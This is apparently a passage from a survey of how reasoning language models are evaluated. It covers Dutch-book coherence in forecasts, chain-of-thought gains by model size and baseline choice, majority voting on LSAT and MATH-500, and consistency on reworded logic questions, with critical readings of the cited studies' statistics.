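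If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and bets at those odds, a trader can sell it two tickets. One costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the event happens, and the other costs $0.50 and pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 either way, for a sure profit of 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book, and a set of probabilities that allows none is coherent.

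Paleka and colleagues calculated the guaranteed profit against a market that adjusts its prices as people trade. For an event with probability *a* and a negation with probability *b*, it is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

*V* is about 0.01 for 0.6 and 0.5, and this value was used as the threshold for a violation. For 0.89 and 0.01, the total also differs from 1 by 0.1, but *V* is about 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

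The forecasts in the example can be repaired by lowering both by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false), so lower is better. These are the totals for the two forecasts:

| Forecasts | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 |
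| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The total error falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones always lowers the total error, by at least the squared distance moved. But the repair used only the two forecasts, so it would have been the same for an election or a coin toss. If the event was almost certain, 0.55 is still a poor forecast. The guarantee also applies only to the total, not to each question. If the event happens, the error on the original question rises from 0.16 to 0.2025.

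### Correlation across models and changes to one model

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%. The table shows how strongly incoherence correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means the less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. The last row instead uses the models' error rates on MMLU.

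| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The best single check was on conditional probabilities, where the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both A and B. The check on negations was useful for one set of questions and misleading for the other. The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU, a benchmark that doesn't test forecasting. This suggests that much of the correlation reflects general ability, which Paleka and colleagues agree is part of the explanation.

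Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger correlation among 15 newer models, which forecast how much a stock's price would move the next day. The correlation between the models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy was 0.91. But coherence varied far more than accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked, while the average Brier score varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

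These correlations come from comparing different models. A more capable model may be both more coherent and more accurate, even if making a given model more coherent does not improve its accuracy. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the coherence of a single model.

Paleka and colleagues did this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It prompts a model for the probabilities of an event and of related statements, repairs them as in the example, and returns the repaired probability of the event. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini, in some versions repeating the repair up to four times. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the repair, but they did not reliably become more coherent on other checks or more accurate. The researchers tried only a few versions because of the cost, but the result fits the arithmetic, because Dragonevskiy's guarantee covers the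 total error over all the related questions, while ArbitrageForecaster returns a forecast for only one of them.

Other ways of increasing consistency can improve accuracy, as counterfactual-consistency prompting did. But that method makes the model reconsider its answer, whereas ArbitrageForecaster only adjusts the forecast probabilities.

A model trained for coherence can also learn to give uninformative answers, much like the answer "1". Forecasting 50% for everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including the one on negations. Dragonevskiy trained small models to avoid guaranteed losses to a simulated trader. Losses on statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the models' probabilities became uninformative. Adding a term for calibration (statements given a probability of 70% should be true about 70% of the time) prevented this without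 reducing accuracy on the task. In a later experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had close to zero incoherence but was almost completely certain about most statements. Such answers can be perfectly coherent even when they are wrong, since a probability of 1 for a false statement and 0 for its negation still add up to 1.

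## Model size and the choice of baseline

Writing out reasoning steps helps some models much more than others. The first explanation was model size, with large models gaining accuracy and small ones losing it. This has been hard to test because the measured gain depends on how researchers obtain the direct answers they compare against.

### The early results

Wei and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy with direct answers, then with steps, on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA:

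| Model | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 420 million | 2.6% / 0.4% | 46.4% / 24.9% |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2% / 1.6% | 54.1% / 46.8% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% / 14.3% | 62.4% / 65.4% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% / 4.1% | 55.6% / 53.5% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% / 29.9% | 58.4% / 63.4% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% / 56.9% | 68.6% / 77.8% |

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and that smaller models write fluent but illogical chains. In one problem, a 4-foot wire is cut into 6-inch pieces, and the model has to find the number of pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and correctly answered 8.

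The threshold was less sharp than this conclusion suggests. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 62B tripled its accuracy on GSM8K and rose from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. Some of the losses in small models had little to do with logic. Wei and colleagues noticed that these models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that a program could read, which is probably why the smallest LaMDA scored 24.9% on questions where guessing gets about half right.

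*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured how often reasoning steps change a model's answer. On seven of eight multiple-choice tasks, they changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from the steps. In the largest model, the steps changed more than 60% of answers to algebra questions but fewer than 10% on three sets of science questions, where the model was already 82 to 96% correct without them. On addition problems, the steps changed answers less often in larger models and, at any given model size, on easier problems.

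Reasoning steps can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. The 175-billion-parameter model's answers depended more on its steps in LogiQA, a set of logic questions, than in any other task except algebra, yet the steps raised its accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Many of the changed answers must have gone from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another.

### Small models that learn from large ones

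A model with 8 billion parameters can now benefit greatly from writing out its steps. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, report that Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt and 25.9% when it had no room to write steps. PaLM 8B had scored 4.1% with steps. The two models' prompts differed, but that alone can't explain a gap this large.

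One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits distillation for the performance of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which beat several larger models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models also tend to rely on their reasoning steps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model size at which these steps start to help is still shrinking.

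Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from distillation with long chains of thought or from a larger teacher. They did better when the training data mixed long and short chains. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which even a small amount of long reasoning data sharply lowered the performance of small models. In *StyleBench* (2025), methods that search through several lines of reasoning could lower the accuracy of models under 5 billion parameters, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting was the steadiest method for structured mathematics at every size.

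The old warning that small models write illogical chains of thought still applies to very small models and to tasks far beyond a model's ability, but not to small models in general. Ariel and colleagues compared eight model series, each made up of different-sized models from one developer and one generation. Reasoning in steps lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the eight series on any benchmark.

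The finding that larger models change their answers less often also does not hold on every task. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) asked 25 open models to track letters in four boxes and write down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, carried the wrong arrangement through to its answer 16 to 18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so at least 97% of the time.

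None of the models could solve this puzzle without steps when it had four or more swaps. With two swaps, accuracy without steps rose from 9% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. This suggests that a large model's answer depends heavily on its steps when it can't solve the task without them, and less when it can. That would reconcile Xin's results with the earlier ones.

Xin also concludes, on weaker evidence, that small models rely less on their steps, even when those steps are right. After the edit, the 0.6-billion-parameter base model returned to the correct arrangement only 4% of the time and gave another wrong arrangement 77% of the time. It seems to have lost track of the letters more than it ignored what was written.

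### Three cases

These results suggest that a model's ability on the particular task matters more than its parameter count. The table gives invented numbers for paired yes-or-no questions, answered first directly and then with steps. The numbers for answers with steps are calculated as if each chain were right or wrong independently of the chain for the paired question.

| Model | Accuracy per question | Inconsistency rate |
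|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% / 45% | 90% / 50% |
| Middling | 65% / 90% | 50% / 18% |
| Strong | 96% / 97% | 8% / 6% |

The weak model is like the one in the page-count example, which answered "yes" to everything until it wrote out unreliable steps. With the steps, it contradicts itself less but is wrong slightly more often. Something like this may have happened in the three LLaMA models that lost accuracy on before-and-after questions. Two of them had 70 billion parameters, so "weak" has to mean weak at the task rather than small.

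The mid-sized model can carry out each step but can't solve the whole problem at once. It gains the most in both consistency and accuracy, and this is the case where greater consistency is a fair sign of greater accuracy. But if its steps repeatedly rely on the same false fact, the independence assumption fails and the model can become consistently wrong.

The strong model gets only 4% of its answers wrong, so its accuracy can rise by at most 4 points, and its inconsistency rate can fall by at most 8 points. Both should therefore change only slightly, even if the steps work perfectly.

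A strong model can also show a small gain from chain-of-thought prompting if it writes out its reasoning even when asked for a direct answer. Both sets of answers then involve reasoning, so the difference between them will be small however much the reasoning contributes.

### Requested and forced baselines

Ariel and colleagues studied how often this happens and how much it matters. They reviewed 20 published comparisons of prompting methods and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model could write an answer of any length.

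Their main experiment used 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, repeated it, as did Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard and HotpotQA, which asks about facts spread over several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered in three ways:

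- With chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step."
- For the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer alone, without any working.
- For the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens (64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names).

One MATH-500 problem was to find the number that 10 can be multiplied by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. The correct answer was 3/2. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model still spent 84 tokens explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and it answered correctly. When the researchers began the answer for it, the model incorrectly wrote "10 × 3/2".

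Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, and write *w* for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. *w* averaged 43% across the 29 models on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% across the 28 tested on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0 to 100%.

A long answer may just restate the question without any reasoning. Another language model checked a sample of the answers and found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. For Qwen4-Max, *w* was very close to the true figure on mathematics, because all 80 of its long answers in the sample contained a reasoning step.

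The wording of the request greatly affected how many answers were long. Almost every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt said nothing about working, and a third were still long when it added "Do not show any working under any circumstances". Accuracy in the requested baseline rose and fell with *w*, but average accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings.

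A model can still reason in its answer when its reasoning mode is switched off. In Qwen3 models, the switch inserts an empty block where the reasoning would normally go (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The model has learned to answer directly after an empty block, but nothing requires it to. Conversely, an instruction to answer without reasoning can suppress reasoning that is switched on. In *Post-Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B received this instruction with its reasoning mode on and left the block empty on 78% of the problems from one mathematics competition.

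How often models reason unasked also depends on the type of question. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with their reasoning modes off or, for one model, at the lowest setting. They measured how many answers contained a visible reasoning step:

| Type of question | Reasoning mode off | Also told to give no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
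| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Lei and colleagues also tried starting the answer for four of the models, which lowered their average accuracy on open-ended mathematics from 83.8% to 32.8%. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 9.3 points lower with this method than with a strict request not to reason. Almost no answers contained reasoning under that request, so starting the answer must also lower accuracy in some way other than by removing reasoning. Some models left the answer box empty or unclosed, and others gave an answer and then revised it, although only the first answer counted.

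A forced baseline can therefore underestimate how well a model answers directly, which exaggerates the gain from writing out steps. In some models, forcing a direct answer raises the score instead. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the 29 models, rarely wrote any working when asked for the answer alone. It scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked this way and 50.7% when the researchers started its reply.

### Qwen4-Max and the correction

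On 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, chain-of-thought prompting raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the requested baseline (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over the forced baseline (12.5 to 19.5). The requested baseline asked for the answer alone, but the model gave a long answer 79% of the time.

A simple calculation links the two gains. Let *C* be accuracy with steps, *F* accuracy in the forced baseline and *R* accuracy in the requested one. If long requested answers are as accurate as answers with steps, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

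$$R = wC + (1-w)F$$

and subtracting both sides from *C* gives

$$C - R = (1-w)(C-F)$$

The right-hand side is the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max it is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Most of the difference between the two baselines therefore came from reasoning that the model wrote without being asked.

Ariel and colleagues also gave the model 100 questions from each of the four benchmarks:

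| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, forced | 90.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| Accuracy, requested | 94.9% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy with steps | 96.3% | 98.9% | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| Long requested answers (*w*) | 76% | 76% | 39% | 1% |
| Gain over forced | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain over requested | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Corrected gain | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

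Here *w* on HotpotQA counts answers over 64 tokens. The correction works well for this model, but one model is a limited test, and the correction's assumptions are only roughly true. Across the 29 models, long requested answers on MATH-500 were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for answers with steps to the same questions.

To test the correction more widely, the researchers took every pair of open-weight models and checked which gained more from steps. Changing the baseline reversed the result for about one pair in five. If the correction worked perfectly, the corrected gains would rank the models exactly as the requested baseline does. The table shows how many pairs were in the wrong order:

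| Benchmark | Pairs | Wrong order, forced gain | Wrong order, corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 406 | 83 | 48 |
| MATH-500 | 406 | 84 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict scoring | 378 | 68 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, lenient scoring | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA | 406 | 84 | 88 |

Strict scoring accepts a correct answer only in the required format. On BIG-Bench Hard, when short answers were requested, they often lacked the answer box, so formatting made the baselines differ, and *w* could not correct for this. On HotpotQA, length was a poor sign of reasoning, and steps added only 0.7 points in the median model, so a tiny difference between the baselines could reverse a pair.

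### What this means for claims about size

Ariel and colleagues used their eight series of models to check whether larger models gain more from steps. The answer depended on the baseline:

| Benchmark | Series where gain rose with size, requested | Series where gain rose with size, forced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

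With only eight series, a difference of two or three is weak evidence of a general pattern. But the choice of baseline clearly can change the conclusion, and not always in the same direction. One reason is that *w* does not consistently rise or fall with model size. On GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave long answers to 41% of questions and the 8-billion-parameter version to 27%, while the largest Mistral model did so on fewer than 1%. On MATH-500, the larger Llama model gave long answers to 8% of questions and the smaller one to 11%. When the smaller model reasons more often without being asked, the requested baseline reduces its gain more than the larger model's, so gains can appear to grow with size.

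Size is also only a rough guide to ability. The researchers compared each of the 29 models' gains with the accuracy of its direct answers. On MATH-500, a model with 10 points higher direct accuracy gained about 11 points more from steps under the forced baseline, but only 0.3 points more under the requested one. A requested baseline can therefore hide much of the extra gain that stronger models get from steps.

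This advantage disappears when a benchmark becomes too easy. These are GSM8K results against the forced baseline:

| Model | Forced | With steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.3% | 94.4% | 70.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 29.4% | 95.1% | 65.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.2% | 96.8% | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 69.2% | 97.0% | 27.8 |
| Qwen4-Max | 90.2% | 96.3% | 6.1 |

Qwen4-Max was tested on only 100 of the questions, with strict scoring, while the other models were tested on all 1,319 with lenient scoring. Every model reaches a final accuracy between 94% and 97%, so the gain depends almost entirely on its starting accuracy. Qwen4-Max gains the least because it can answer nine out of ten of these questions without writing any steps.

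The choice of baseline probably affects the results from 2022 less. Wei and colleagues obtained direct answers by prompting the model with example questions followed only by their answers. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples in the prompt, the average share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The models of 2022 also typically were not trained to reason without being asked.

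The right baseline depends on the purpose. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt for Qwen4-Max can be expected to gain about 2.7 points on problems like those in MATH-500. Someone who wants to save money by cutting off the model's working should expect to lose about 13 points, the difference between the two baselines. Researchers measuring what the steps themselves contribute need something like the forced baseline, but they have to allow for the fact that starting the reply for the model can lower its accuracy. They may have little choice of baseline with the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

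Ariel and colleagues measured only accuracy, so they did not test whether the baseline distorts gains in consistency in the same way. The correction would not apply directly to consistency, because a contradiction involves two answers. If a model reasoned unasked on 79% of questions, independently for each one, it would reason on both questions in 62% of pairs, on neither in 4% and on only one in 33%. Answers could contradict each other more often in pairs where only one comes from reasoning than in either of the other kinds, and multiplying by 1 − *w* does not account for these mixed pairs.

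The problem may be smaller for paired questions, because models rarely reason without being asked when the answer is "yes" or "no", though this depends on how much working the question needs. When Lei and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions with numerical answers into yes-or-no form, Qwen3-32B still reasoned on 37% of them with its reasoning mode off. A model might also reason without being asked on a before-and-after question that requires it to work out two dates from an article.

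## What prompts and votes add to the strongest models

Studies of strong models from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that a step-by-step prompt or a majority vote changes accuracy by less than two percentage points. This could be because a model has almost no errors left to correct, already reasons step by step without the prompt, or repeats the same error in every sample. A study may also be too small to detect a gain.

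### Five votes on a law school exam

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. The main test was the April 2025 exam, which has 77 questions and is too recent to have been in any of the models' training data. Ku also used ten older exams, with 1,037 questions in total, which could have been in their training data.

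For the vote, each model answered every question five times. On the 2025 exam, GPT-5 got 75 questions right (97.4%) with its first answer and the same 75 with the vote. Suppose instead that it had a 2.6% chance of error on every question, independently in each sample. The vote would then fail only if at least three of the five samples were wrong, which has a probability of at most

$$10(0.026)^3(0.974)^2 + 5(0.026)^4(0.974) + (0.026)^5 \approx 0.00017$$

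GPT-5's errors were concentrated on two questions. If they had been independent across samples, majority voting would have been about 99.98% accurate, and GPT-5 would almost certainly have answered all 77 questions correctly. Ku reports that the strongest models gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, so voting could not correct it.

The older exams give a different picture. The last column of this table is the net fall in errors, as a share of the errors in the first of the five samples:

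| Model | Separate single run | First of five samples | Vote of five | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 14% |
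| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 9% |

The two small models gained 4.9 and 3.9 points, more than any of the others, and each gained 3.9 points on the 2025 exam. Ku concludes that voting can do little for the strongest models because their errors are deterministic. But GPT-5's first sample missed 28 of the older questions, and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answers wrong, so at most ten of those errors can have occurred in all five samples. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more points only because it had many more errors. Voting corrected 98 of its answers and made 58 right answers wrong.

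GPT-5's gain is also smaller when compared with the separate single run, in which it got 1,025 questions right, two fewer than with the vote. That run beat the first of the five samples by 16 questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because only five questions changed between right and wrong when Ku shuffled the answer options and ran GPT-5 again. Something about the voting experiment, such as a sampling setting, may have made single answers less reliable, in which case the vote mostly made up for that loss. For four of the top five models, the vote gained 0.2 points or less over the separate run.

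On the 2025 exam, each question is worth 1.3 points, so luck matters more. The perfect score in the paper's title comes from one run in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered all 77 questions correctly. In the voting experiment, the model's first sample missed two questions and its vote missed one.

### Prompts compared with switching off thinking

Ku also compared three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer, the second told the model that it was an expert LSAT instructor and gave it a procedure for working through the question, and the third told it to reply with a single letter. On the older exams, changing the prompt moved each of the six stronger models' scores by at most 0.8 points, and GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%.

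This doesn't show that reasoning steps are useless to these models. An instruction to reply with one letter restricts only the visible reply, so a reasoning model can still write a long chain of thought first. This is another baseline that only asks the model to answer directly, and for Qwen4-Max such a baseline hid most of the gain from reasoning steps.

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, allowed Ku to switch their thinking off:

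| Model and exams | Thinking on | Thinking off | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 exam | 98.7% | 93.5% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 exam | 98.7% | 90.9% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5, older exams | 98.8% | 95.5% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, older exams | 97.9% | 95.4% | 2.5 |

The largest loss, almost 8 points, is only six questions, so the figures for the older exams are more reliable. By those figures, thinking removed about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and just over half of Claude's. Nearly all of Claude's improvement on those exams came from logical reasoning, where its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 97.9%. In reading comprehension, it rose only from 97.5% to 97.8%.

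Reasoning could help more than this, because models often reason in their answers to multiple-choice questions even with their reasoning modes off, as Lei and colleagues found. If GPT-5 and Claude did this too, some answers in the "thinking off" column also benefited from reasoning.

### Small gains at many times the cost

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) argues that sampling many answers has become wasteful. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA when it used 20 samples instead of one, which took about 20 times as many tokens. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three, and 99.6% with 15, which took about 15 times as many tokens as one.

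These gains amount to very few questions. Flash-Lite answered 250, so its gain of 0.4 points is one question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 1.6 points is eight questions if it answered all of MATH-500, or four if it answered 250. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

Loo also replaced the majority vote with a second model that read the samples and chose the answer it judged most consistent. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite did best with about ten samples and slightly worse with more than 15. The extra samples may have introduced errors, as Loo suggests, but the dip was small enough to be chance, and a model reading 20 solutions can make mistakes that a simple count would not.

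Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, a reduction of four fifths, and most of the improvement came from the first three samples. Whether the gain is worth the money depends on how much harm an error would do. Extra samples are probably a poor use of tokens for homework help, but they might be worthwhile for a calculation that nobody will check.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports larger effects, including one in the wrong direction. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with one sample and with votes of five and 20:

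| Model | One sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Mehta concludes that voting helps GPT-5.2 and harms Claude. Each sample in a vote is a separate run with no access to the others, so asking for more samples can't make the model reconsider an answer. This rules out Mehta's suggestion that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains and abandons answers that were right at first.

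The evidence that voting harmed Claude is also weak. With 20 votes, 14 of its wrong answers became right and 18 of its right answers became wrong, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. (These counts imply 74 right answers out of 100, and the reported 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems.) GPT-5.2's gain with five votes is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.031), but it is the only significant result among eight accuracy results, and the gain with 20 votes is not significant.

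The low starting scores are another reason for doubt. Ariel and colleagues found that a much smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, scored 94.4% on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt, so 78% is surprisingly low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Mehta capped each reply at 1,024 tokens and extracted answers with a program that took the last number in the text if its other methods failed. Some of the errors were probably correct answers that the program misread or solutions cut off by the token limit. Voting can remove such errors if they vary between samples, but that is weak evidence of better reasoning.

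Claude's answer with steps differed from its direct answer in 27% of chains in Mehta's one-sample test, 89% in the five-sample test and 66% in the 20-sample test. These shares should be roughly equal, because the chains came from the same model, prompt and problems each time. Something besides the number of samples must have changed, and until someone finds out what, the Claude results can't show how voting affects the model.

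### Reworded logic questions

The LSAT, HotpotQA and mathematics results measure accuracy on separate questions. To see whether prompts or longer reasoning also make a strong model more consistent, researchers need groups of related questions, like those Gu and Chen built. Their test has 350 families of five questions, and a family counts toward the consistency score only if the model answers all five correctly.

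They ran GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini with OpenAI's setting for reasoning effort at "none" and at "high". They also tried a prompt that told the model to think step by step about the logical structure of the problem:

| Model and reasoning effort | Original questions right | Consistent families | Consistent families, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, none | 98.9% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
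| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0% | 85.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4, none | 98.9% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on five more families, which could be chance, and GPT-5.4 showed no net change. A ceiling effect can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's small gain, because almost 40% of its families were inconsistent. The models probably weren't already reasoning under the other prompt either, since it asked for only "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and models rarely reason unasked on questions like these.

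Gu and Chen infer that the inconsistency reflects the models' abilities rather than the prompt. But high reasoning effort raised the share of families that GPT-5.4-mini answered consistently by 25 points, so the model could answer those additional families correctly, even though asking it for steps was not enough to make it do so. Perhaps the steps it wrote on request were short and mostly supported its first answer, while the longer reasoning gave it a chance to work through the negations.

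Reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini more consistent and also more accurate across all 1,750 questions, even though its accuracy on the original questions fell from 98.9% to 96.0%. Gu and Chen report how often the model answered both an original question and each type of reformulation correctly. Adding up these figures gives an overall accuracy of about 91% without reasoning and at least 94% with it. With reasoning, the model gave ten fewer right answers to the original questions but many more to the reformulations.

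The same calculation helps explain how a model that is 98.9% accurate on the original questions can fail on two families in five. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini gave between 151 and 167 wrong answers, spread over 139 inconsistent families, so most of those families must have contained just one wrong answer. Rewriting a statement as its contrapositive caused the most trouble, while putting it in the passive voice caused almost none.

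### Why more reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 overall

GPT-5.4 got exactly 303 of the 350 families right at both levels of effort, but they weren't the same families. The test has 50 families in each of seven categories:

| Category | Consistent, effort "none" | Consistent, effort "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 47 |
| Propositional logic | 43 | 50 |
| Conditional fallacies | 42 | 49 |
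| Quantifiers | 46 | 10 |
| The other three categories | 147 | 147 |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 gained 36 families in three categories and lost 36 in the quantifier category, which tests what follows from statements containing words such as "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Without reasoning, it gave that answer five times. Its accuracy on these questions was 98.0% without reasoning and 52.4% with high effort.

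Gu and Chen describe this as excessive caution. The model often refused to draw a conclusion but rarely reversed one. It refused even on 24 of the 50 original questions, and these refusals account for all but one of its errors on original questions in the whole test. Refusals were most common after a double negation (38 of 50) and rare after a contrapositive (5 of 50).

Some of this may come from a difference between everyday speech and formal logic. In everyday speech, "all the guests brought wine" implies that there were guests, but in modern formal logic it doesn't, so "some guest brought wine" does not follow. If the benchmark has questions that go from "all" to "some", a model that reasons at length might apply the strict rule and refuse to answer. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why the model refused to answer some versions of a question but answered others. Whatever their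 cause, the refusals made the model less consistent.

Without the quantifier category, the result is clearly favorable. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original questions is 99.7% at both levels of effort, and the share of consistent families rises from 85.7% to 97.7%. The unchanged total of 303 therefore masks a mix of gains and losses from reasoning, as the averages in the Wharton study did.

### Telling the causes apart

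If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly with one sample, and a vote removes a net share *r* of its errors, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,r$$

The accuracy gained from a vote equals the model's error rate times the share of errors the vote removes. The error rate is small when accuracy is near its ceiling, and the share removed is small when the model repeats the same wrong answers across samples. A vote that removes half of all errors at 98% accuracy adds one percentage point, while a vote that removes a tenth of them at 60% accuracy adds four.

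Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured both factors. The experiment used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and four other open models. Every model answered each problem eight times. These are the averages on MATH-500 for the four models that reasoned and the four that didn't:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
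|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample (range) | 94.8–96.4% | 84.4–90.2% |
| Gain from a vote of eight | 1.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Share of errors removed | 25.0% | 24.9% |

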